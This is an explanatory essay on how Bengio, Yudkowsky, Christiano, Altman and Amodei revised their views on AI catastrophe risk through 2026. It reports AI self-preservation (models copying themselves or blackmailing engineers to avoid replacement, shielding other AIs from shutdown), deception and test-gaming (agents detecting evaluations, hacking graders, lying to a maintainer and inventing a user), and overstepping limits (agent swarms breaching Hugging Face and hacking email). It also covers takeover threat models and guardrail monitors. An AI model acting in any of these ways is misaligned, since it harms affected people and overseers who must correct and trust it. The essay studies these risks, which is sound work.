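In 2023 Bengio relied on argument to make his case, acknowledging that nobody could gather statistics on an event that had never happened. By 2026 he could point to observations. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes him saying, at the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". They included early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize its own circumstances, such as being tested.

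The experiments he mentions most often concern shutdown. When researchers gave models information that a newer system was about to replace them, some tried to copy themselves to other computers or to blackmail the engineer in charge. In other experiments, models disobeyed instructions to protect a different AI from shutdown. He also cites evidence that the most advanced models can often detect tests and behave better as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring.

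In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from 11 September 2026, Bengio traces this behaviour to how companies train their models. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, including survival. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model by trial and error to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Survival helps with almost any goal, as control does in Hinton's argument about subgoals, so a system trained this way will tend to act as if it wanted to survive.

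How much each stage contributes matters because a company could change one and leave the other alone. In April 2026 Bengio said that reward-seeking could hardly explain why a model would protect another AI, so imitation was probably the cause. But he argued in his September post that agents with overlapping goals have good reason to work together, which weakens that inference.

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics can fairly object that researchers built the blackmail scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, but that objection doesn't apply to this breach. Bengio pointed to it in an AFP interview, carried by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and called such autonomous action the central threat. He expects incidents to keep getting more severe as AI becomes more capable, unless companies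 change how they train it.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to develop that different kind of training. Fortune (2025) puts its initial funding at $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, but Be Giant is Canadian and probably means Canadian dollars, which would make the figure about US$29 million. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany added C$300 million (US$216 million).

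Its main project is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one part of the system that generates theories about what causes what in the world, and another that uses them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no lasting goals, and its only "actions" would be to calculate probabilities. Bengio argues that it would be safe because a system with no preference about the state of the world has no reason to deceive anyone.

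An ordinary chatbot is a poor starting point, because it learns what people are likely to say, and people say false things. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would use much the same text but label it differently. He would tag most sentences as "someone said this" and a much smaller set, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as "this is true". The model would then look for the facts that best explain everything in the data, including why people said what they did.

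The training target comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

An explanation scores well if it makes the data likely and was plausible to begin with, and Bengio's method treats shorter explanations as more plausible. Suppose that many people write that the Earth is flat. A flat Earth would explain their posts, but it would make everything else known about the planet very improbable. The theory that these people share a false belief explains their posts and fits the other evidence. Users could then ask about the Earth itself, using the "this is true" tag, and get a probability along with a measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

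Bengio wants companies to use this predictor first as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by other researchers, calls Scientist AI the most holistic "safety by design" framework its authors know of, and says it could in principle act as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built. Bengio is more cautious, because no neural network is perfect and a clever agent trained separately might learn to find the cases the guardrail gets wrong.

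His longer-term answer is to turn the predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then carry out the best one. The same network would choose the actions and estimate their harm, and its training would discourage it from exploiting questions on which its estimates are unreliable. This is a large change from the 2025 paper, which described the system as "explicitly designed to be non-agentic from the outset". It also weakens the comparison with a weather model, since a system that picks actions to reach goals is no longer indifferent to the result.

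LawZero published a formal mathematical safety case for the non-agentic version in July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). Bengio says that, if training meets certain conditions, the system has almost no chance of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly connected network could reach only by incredible luck. He believes similar mathematics applies to the agentic version. The guarantee covers harm the AI causes by pursuing its own goals, but not harm its users ask for.

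### More hopeful about the design than about the race

This work has made Bengio more hopeful. In 2023 he told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three months later he attributed the change mainly to about eight months of mathematical work. In his October letter, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of reaching AI that people can keep under control.

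He has sounded as alarmed as ever in the same period. In September, an AFP headline quoted him as saying "we're losing control", although in the full sentence he was explaining why companies say it. In his October letter, he wrote that governments were not on track to regulate in time and that no company was prepared to build AI safely. CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* on 24 November. Bengio has become more confident that a safe design exists, but he doubts that the companies racing each other will adopt one in time.

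He does not seem to have replaced the 20% with a new figure, and the total could have risen or fallen. In his formula, a safe design would lower P_C in a world that used it. But P_A has presumably risen as the technology has advanced, and an honest AI does little to reduce P_B, which includes the danger of people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. He told 80,000 Hours that this was now probably more likely than a loss of control.

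Bengio now gives a threshold for acceptable risk rather than an estimate of the risk. He said in October 2025, and again in April 2026, that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. Reporting 1% as his p(doom) misreads him. With a threshold that low, his advice would be the same whether the risk were 2% or 80%, which may be why he no longer gives an estimate. In October 2026 he went further and wrote that no level of risk was acceptable. He can't mean this literally, since he concedes that the guarantee for his own design falls short of 100%.

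Bengio's history also gives a reason to discount his optimism. He says he ignored the danger for years because he wanted to feel good about his work. He now works on Scientist AI, and he accepts that the same bias affects him. But he has at least set out mathematical conditions that others can check, which he never did for his earlier belief that the danger was remote.

### What critics say about the design

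In a comment under the 80,000 Hours summary, Linch doubted that a truth-seeking adviser could compete with an AI that acts for itself. An army whose AI does the shooting would have an advantage over one whose AI only tells soldiers where to aim, Linch argued, and businesses would face similar pressure. Bengio's planned agent is meant to remove this disadvantage, but Linch couldn't see how it would match ordinary agents without the reinforcement learning that makes them effective.

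Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that Scientist AI would probably still end with everyone dying, though he considered it a better starting point than current methods. He reasoned that a few careful people might ask it whether their plan for superintelligence was safe and stop if the answer was no, but many others would only ask it how to build superintelligence. Still others would rush to build it before those reckless people did, using a plan that would probably fail. Because honest answers would help only if people acted on them, Dickens saw more promise in the design if a global ban on superintelligence came first. Bengio accepts much of this, and wants a treaty in which countries agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

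Time and money may be the hardest problems. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because only the objective and the presentation of the data would change. But a frontier model would still cost billions, far more than LawZero has, so it plans to start with small models and by retraining existing ones to be more honest. The earliest versions will therefore probably lack the mathematical guarantee, since retraining an existing model loses it and Bengio concedes that the first rough systems probably won't meet its conditions either. He thinks they would still be much better than today's monitors and would allow more time to develop the full version.

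## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano: two safety researchers who grew more worried

Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when AI did things they had thought were decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already spent years studying how AI might escape human control, and much of that time arguing with each other about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed the estimates that people who took the risk seriously held that March. Christiano was at 10–20%, the average alignment researcher at about 30%, and Yudkowsky apparently above 90%. Yudkowsky had lost nearly all hope a year earlier. Christiano remained one of the calmer people in AI safety until 2026, when he began to warn that an AI takeover could come within a year.

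### Yudkowsky's turn came before ChatGPT

Yudkowsky was already a pessimist before ChatGPT, though most people first heard of him in the spring of 2023. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began publishing long written discussions between him and other researchers. In one, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and could see no way out through hard work alone. In another, he conceded that one approach "permits death with more dignity" than others, though not survival.

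On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky developed that phrase into a post, "Death with Dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening: "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". He ended the post by inviting readers to treat it all as an April Fools' joke if they preferred. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that invitation were jokes.

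The post contains no p(doom), but Yudkowsky wrote of projects that double humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". If both figures round to zero, the first was below 0.25%. The line is a joke about rounding and would be weak evidence on its own, but he has given a similar number elsewhere. In The New York Times' profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025), the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

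In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky recalled working hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. He did not say when that was, but his estimate had fallen to almost zero by April 2022, so no later drop could have been nearly as large.

Yudkowsky thought that nobody, including MIRI, had an alignment method likely to work, and that very few talented people were looking for one. He expected competition to make caution useless, so that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He had also stopped trusting promising ideas. He thought a plan that seemed to have a 40% chance of working really had almost none, because nobody could fully test it in advance and unforeseen problems were much more common than unforeseen luck. These reasons had little to do with any particular AI system.

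Much of this is evidence that people had failed so far, and Yudkowsky was also complaining that hardly anyone had tried. A few dozen researchers failing to solve a problem is a weak sign that thousands would fail too. It is a stronger reason for despair if little time remains or if nobody will recruit the thousands, and he believed both.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to become. But his estimate of the risk was already so high that it could barely rise.

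### Why he expects the first failure to be fatal

Yudkowsky set out his full argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT. It depends on two claims, one about how training works and one about how engineers learn.

Training selects for good behaviour, but many different goals could lead to the same behaviour while the system is weak and people are watching it. Those goals may lead to different behaviour once the system is much more capable, or in situations unlike any in training. Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting sex, food and status instead, and when they became clever enough they invented contraception. He expects training to produce the same kind of mismatch, and more training of the same sort would only improve the behaviour developers can see.

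This would be an ordinary engineering problem if people could fix it by trial and error, as rocket engineers do when their prototypes explode. But developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to take over, and those tests can't show what it would do if it were strong enough. The first real test of whether an AI's goals are safe therefore comes when it is able to defeat humanity. If its goals are not safe, everyone dies, so nobody can correct the mistake.

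Christiano replied later that month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He accepted that people must succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone, but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Researchers can catch weaker models deceiving people, study why they do it, and use those models to help with alignment research. This point greatly affects how pessimistic a person should be. Early failures are useful practice if weak and strong systems fail in similar ways, but that practice may leave people with false confidence if a system starts behaving differently because it has become strong enough to win.

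### From a shutdown to a treaty

After ChatGPT, Yudkowsky changed his audience and his demands. In a TIME article of 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, rather than the six-month pause he had refused to endorse. He also wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone would die.

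MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that it had also become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority but continued some technical research. One reader of MIRI's strategy update welcomed the change but wondered how well it would suit staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment.

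ChatGPT probably mattered to Yudkowsky mainly through its political effects. When MIRI resumed its newsletter after almost two years, it listed the chatbot's release, and its reported 100 million users within two months, among the important events its readers had missed. Legislators who had used ChatGPT were more likely to listen to a warning about its successors. The release may therefore have made him slightly more hopeful, if it affected his view of humanity's chances at all.

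In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes them as predicting, more narrowly than the book's title, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". A different method, developed slowly and with much better understanding, might not be fatal.

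When Semafor asked Yudkowsky about the blunt tone, he said that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he said (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

Because the book's claim is conditional, it leaves room for hope that nobody will build superintelligence. Soares put a rough number on this in October 2026. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thinks the odds are better than even that humanity does not have ten years left. Suppose that he gives a 95% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives. An overall risk of just over 50% would then require about a 53% chance that someone builds it in time to kill everyone within the decade:

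0.53 × 0.95 ≈ 0.50

In that case he would still give almost even odds that nobody builds it so soon. Yudkowsky may not share these figures, but by the same reasoning, someone can be nearly certain about what superintelligence would do and still campaign against building it.

Critics dispute the book's near-certainty about catastrophe. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a reply from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. The essay treats the book as the closest thing to a standard case for catastrophe and objects that no observation could count against that case. The objection is fair for the last step of the argument, since nobody can run the experiment and report the result, but people can check some of the earlier steps. For example, if agents trained to maximise a score never tried to deceive anyone or escape their limits as they became more capable,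 Yudkowsky's account of training would look much weaker.

The events of 2026, by contrast, support the claim that training on rewards can produce behaviour nobody intended. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, on the first anniversary of the book's publication. By their account, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and in July started hacking other companies, as in the Hugging Face breach that Bengio cites. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and investigated their own mortality. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and people learned in August that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. These events do not show that such behaviour must end in extinction, because people were able to shut the agents down.

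The three writers gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", a more hopeful tone than that of "Death with Dignity". Their cause had also made some political progress. In January Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress, and its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Axios reported that by September Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. But no government had adopted one by December 2026, and a worldwide ban would need China's agreement.

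### Christiano's separate probabilities in 2023

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ratings-based training method that Hinton considers inadequate. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he told the podcast *Bankless* that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. According to Fortune (2023), he also gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

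Some listeners confused Christiano's two probability estimates, so he published a longer list on LessWrong that month. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" as more than half.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| by AI that humans build | 15% |
| by more advanced AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
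| because of a takeover | 11% |
| for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

The 15% covers anything that happens before human thinking is basically obsolete, as the copy of the list in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows. Christiano thought it was the only figure that had much to do with his job. He said he had thought about the others "a bit in passing".

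The 46% is not the sum of the first two totals, because the 11% for deaths in a takeover is part of both. Christiano instead added takeover, deaths for other reasons, and a third category in which people ruin the future in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dictatorship:

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

So most of the "50-50 chance of doom" from the podcast was a chance of outcomes other than death. Christiano thought many people might survive even a takeover, since AI systems might care about humans a little. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another without learning anything new.

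These all-things-considered estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. In a comment under the post, Christiano estimated that the 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody tried. He also wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be. He was not persuaded by arguments that it was the likely default or by assurances that it would be easy to avoid.

In October 2023, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. Patel called these timelines "relatively modest".

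### A one-year risk in 2026

Christiano later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee. In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In the main text he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

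Two months later he sounded much more alarmed. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 10 November by telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". On 16 November, he told Patel that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

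| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Condition | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control | None | 1 year | 4% |
| 9 September | Irreversible loss of control | None | 3 years | 15% |
| 10 November | Normal life ends because of misaligned AI | None stated | 1 year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| November | AI takeover | AI labs take no proactive steps | 3 years | About 50% |
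| 16 November | AI takeover | None | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | No slowdown | 1 year | About one-third |

The 20% in the table covers a broader outcome than takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes Christiano as including people who are dead, enslaved or affected by "collateral damage". Wilkins also quotes him as comparing the risk of takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and interprets this as the risk over the next year or so. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period as three years. That fits his other answers better because, if a takeover requires superintelligence, it can't have a 50% chance of happening within a year if superintelligence has only a one-third chance of arriving in that time.

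Christiano's 22% from 2023 covered a takeover at any time, while his new 10% covers only the next 12 months, so the lower number doesn't show that he has become less worried. His total must now be at least 10%, because it includes the one-year risk, but it could be 25% or 60%. The 10% is even less comparable with the 46%, since more than half of that earlier figure came from outcomes other than takeover. He has not published a new list.

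September's 4% is a much better comparison, because it covers the same length of time and nearly the same outcome. On that basis, his estimate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level in two months. Even this may exaggerate the change, because 4% is already "more like" 10% than 1% by ratio. It is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His comments to Patel are stronger evidence that he became more worried in those two months. He said that a hypothetical risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months".

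His remark about the audience's likely cause of death can also be roughly compared with his 2023 estimate. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. Anyone killed by AI would not die of cancer, so an AI accident would need at least a 20% chance of killing a typical listener to be the leading cause. In 2023 he put the chance that most people would die because of a takeover at 11%, so his estimate for that outcome seems to have nearly doubled.

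His estimate of the risk in a world that takes no precautions was about 50% in 2023 and is about 50% now, but the earlier figure had no deadline and the new one covers only three years. Superintelligence may not arrive in that time, so his estimate of the risk if it does must be higher than 50%. He once had very little idea how real the problem was, but in September he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

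### What Christiano says changed his mind

Most of the change comes from his timeline. A 15% chance by 2030 is roughly 2% a year if spread evenly, and he now gives about 33% for a single year, assuming no slowdown. A Dyson sphere is a harder test than superintelligence, but he expects very capable AI to advance so quickly that this can explain only part of the difference.

His main reason is that AI may soon automate AI research. He thinks full automation could be several months to several years away, and that the six months after it could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he told Patel that he had been influenced by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. He also cited a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

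That report led many other people to shorten their timelines. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought some people had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but not the baseline, which is compatible with Christiano's estimate of one-third.

The second reason is how agents behave when companies train them to maximise reward. Christiano told the Toronto audience about a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied about what it had done, invented a second user to argue that the change was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. In 2023 Christiano had listed deceptive behaviour among the things nobody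 could yet predict.

They do not settle the matter, because deceiving one maintainer to pass a test is much less serious than planning to disempower humanity, and developers may be able to train this behaviour away. Christiano worries that such training would only teach models to pass the next inspection. He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but according to Patel's summary of the interview, he gives no current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence.

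Christiano's remedy is narrower than Yudkowsky's. He wants OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and perhaps six to 12. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a lab builds a dangerous model and then slows down, China or another rival could steal the methods and carry on. Better security would therefore make a later pause possible. He admitted that few people share this view, though he thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

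### Sudden or gradual progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for years about how AI would get from human level to far beyond it. Christiano expected a gradual change, by which he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. He reasoned that if a very powerful AI is about to transform the world, a slightly worse one should already be making a great deal of money, so people would see the change coming.

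Yudkowsky thought that the early versions might be much less useful than that. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, but only humans built a space programme. He thought an AI might similarly cross a threshold and go from modest economic importance to overwhelming power before governments understood what was happening. This view strengthens his argument about a fatal first failure, because a sudden jump would leave few intermediate systems to learn from.

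In late-2021 discussions that MIRI published, Yudkowsky and Christiano each tried to get the other to commit to definite predictions. In October Yudkowsky called one result "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and said that the report, if true, looked like a straightforward refutation of Christiano's view.

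They eventually found that their forecasts differed on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, so someone who had considered the two views equally plausible should have shifted to about two to one in his favour. That shift is modest because neither man had thought a gold medal likely.

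Christiano has since moved toward Yudkowsky's view on speed. He told Patel there was "very little chance" that the transition to superintelligence would look smooth, and he now considers possible a six-month burst of progress close to what Yudkowsky feared. But he has not abandoned his earlier picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. Christiano also said in the interview that he was generally happy with many of his past predictions.

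Yudkowsky has conceded less. In his remark about GPT-4, he admitted that the existing approach had gone further than he expected without a catastrophe. His 2026 review describes a long run of increasingly capable agents and increasingly serious incidents, which looks more like Christiano's forecast than his own. Neither man has won on Christiano's original test, since the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone a one-year period.

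The gradual approach has brought the warnings Christiano expected. In Toronto, Gibbs reports, Christiano said recent events were about what he would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". He used to think such warnings would leave researchers time to learn from weaker systems. He no longer trusts that there will be enough time, so he is now asking companies to stop work on their algorithms.

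## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei: company heads who now ask for limits

Christiano aimed his call for a halt mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had asked for a slowdown in September 2026. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Dario Amodei led research there until the end of 2020, then left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Both have warned for years of catastrophe from the technology they are building. Amodei has estimated the odds of catastrophe and Altman rarely has, so the reasons Altman gives and the rules he asks for are the best evidence of whether he has changed his mind.

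### Altman's warnings from 2015 to 2025

In February 2015, before he had an AI company, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His reason resembled the subgoal argument Hinton now uses. A machine pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need, so it might wipe them out without hostility. Altman was ranking threats by severity, and he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

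In a second post, published that March, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested that software able to improve itself should need a person's approval before each new round of improvement, a stricter rule than the waiting period Amodei adopted in 2026.

Altman's most quoted remark from that year is a joke he made at a conference in June, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but in the meantime there would be great companies. People who quote it as a forecast often leave out the part about companies, so it no longer sounds like a joke. The remark isn't evidence that he thought extinction more likely than not.

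In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman about the best and worst cases for AI. He said the worst was "lights out for all of us", but that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil. He had written about such an extreme outcome eight years earlier, and he gave no probability and no new reason to expect it.

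Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement came out. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He probably chose milder words for the senators, rather than becoming more alarmed between the hearing and the statement. He had already discussed extinction in 2015, and he cited no new evidence.

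Altman had also begun to discuss limits by February 2023, when he wrote in an OpenAI post that leading developers might at some point need to limit growth in the computing power they use for training. On 22 May that year, he, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree on a maximum annual rate of growth in AI capability. Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in November 2026, when they proposed limits.

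Altman sounded much calmer in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI had begun advancing towards superintelligence, and that so far life was much less strange than one might expect. He wanted the world to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He was calm because hundreds of millions of people were relying on ChatGPT and society was adapting. That experience is a good reason to think people will adapt to the next chatbot, but Altman did not explain why the system he had feared in 2015, one that could overpower people, had become less likely.

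### Altman in September 2026

In August 2026 Altman said that change had been slower than he expected. He may have meant change in society, because he had high expectations for the technology. At a customer preview of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra, he predicted that it would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters".

Altman sounded more worried in an interview on 2 September at a G20 summit on innovation. He said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on.

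Altman said he was reacting to the speed of progress and the models' superhuman abilities. He denied that he was reacting to one incident, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents that July. His denial is weak evidence about what motivated him, because it would be awkward for him to call his own company's accident the turning point. But he had seen more of what was coming than almost anyone outside OpenAI. Astra was about to come out, and he told Allen that "much, much, much more capable models" would follow.

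He was still far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. "I don't want to go too doomer here," he said, and argued that things had gone better than people expected. He conceded that the challenge gets harder as models improve, but said developers also get better tools for dealing with it. Onstage, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists".

Nine days later, Altman spoke to Fortune's editor-in-chief about what he would do if AI could not be built safely. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He called OpenAI's planned stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and postponed it until 2027. He also hinted at a pact with other companies to slow down. The article gives odds of doom for Musk and Amodei but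 none for Altman.

### Amodei's steady odds and changing requests

Amodei's best-known estimate comes from an October 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett. He put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. His estimate covered AI going wrong by itself, people or countries misusing it, AI provoking conflict, and society failing to cope, so it was much broader than Hinton's 10% for extinction.

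In September 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which was the top of the 10–25% range he gave in 2023. His estimate had risen by roughly half if he had the middle of that range in mind in 2023, about 17%, and hadn't changed if he had the top in mind. A year later, Shontell still reported his estimate as 10–25%.

Amodei's requests to governments and companies changed a great deal over the same three years. He told senators in July 2023 that new models needed safety testing, and in 2025 he campaigned for a national transparency standard. Semafor summarises the advice to democracies in his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The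 Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, went beyond existing Californian and New York law. Amodei then asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and outlined legislation to that end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November.

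| Date | Stated odds of catastrophe | What Amodei or Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10–25% | Safety testing and control of the supply of AI chips |
| 2025 | 25% | A national transparency standard |
| January 2026 | No new figure reported | Limits on chip exports, safety research, transparency rules |
| June 2026 | No new figure reported | Regular risk reports and independent evaluators |
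| September 2026 | 10–25%, as Fortune reported | Slower improvement of AI, with evaluators inside every frontier lab |
| November 2026 | Objects to the idea of fixed odds | Legal limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and on training without matching safety |

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but he was not yet asking for a slowdown. He complained in the same essay that the language of "doomerism", which he said had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often resembled religion or science fiction.

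Amodei's November essay helps explain why his odds stayed the same. He recalled people imagining AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which he called "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make the risk very small.

This can be squared with his having given 25% if that number includes a guess about how people will behave. For illustration, suppose that the risk is 5% if companies and governments choose well and 45% if they choose badly, and that either is equally likely:

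0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%

Someone who believed this would care much less about the 25% than about the difference between 5% and 45%. They would also have good reason to change their policy whenever they saw a better way to get from 45% to 5%, even if their overall estimate never changed.

### Why he now wants to slow down

Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him over the preceding months. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He said this recursive self-improvement had started across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

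The other was the Hugging Face breach, which Altman had refused to treat as decisive. Amodei said the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, so other companies should not dismiss the breach as OpenAI's problem.

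These reasons depend on each other. Slower progress would give developers time to study the breach and fix its causes before anyone built a more powerful swarm, and fast progress would be less alarming if agents' behavior improved as quickly as their abilities. Amodei's forecast assumes that abilities will grow while the flaws remain. Altman's remark about better tools is a reason to doubt that, but the breach shows that one of the leading labs had not trained those flaws out of very capable agents.

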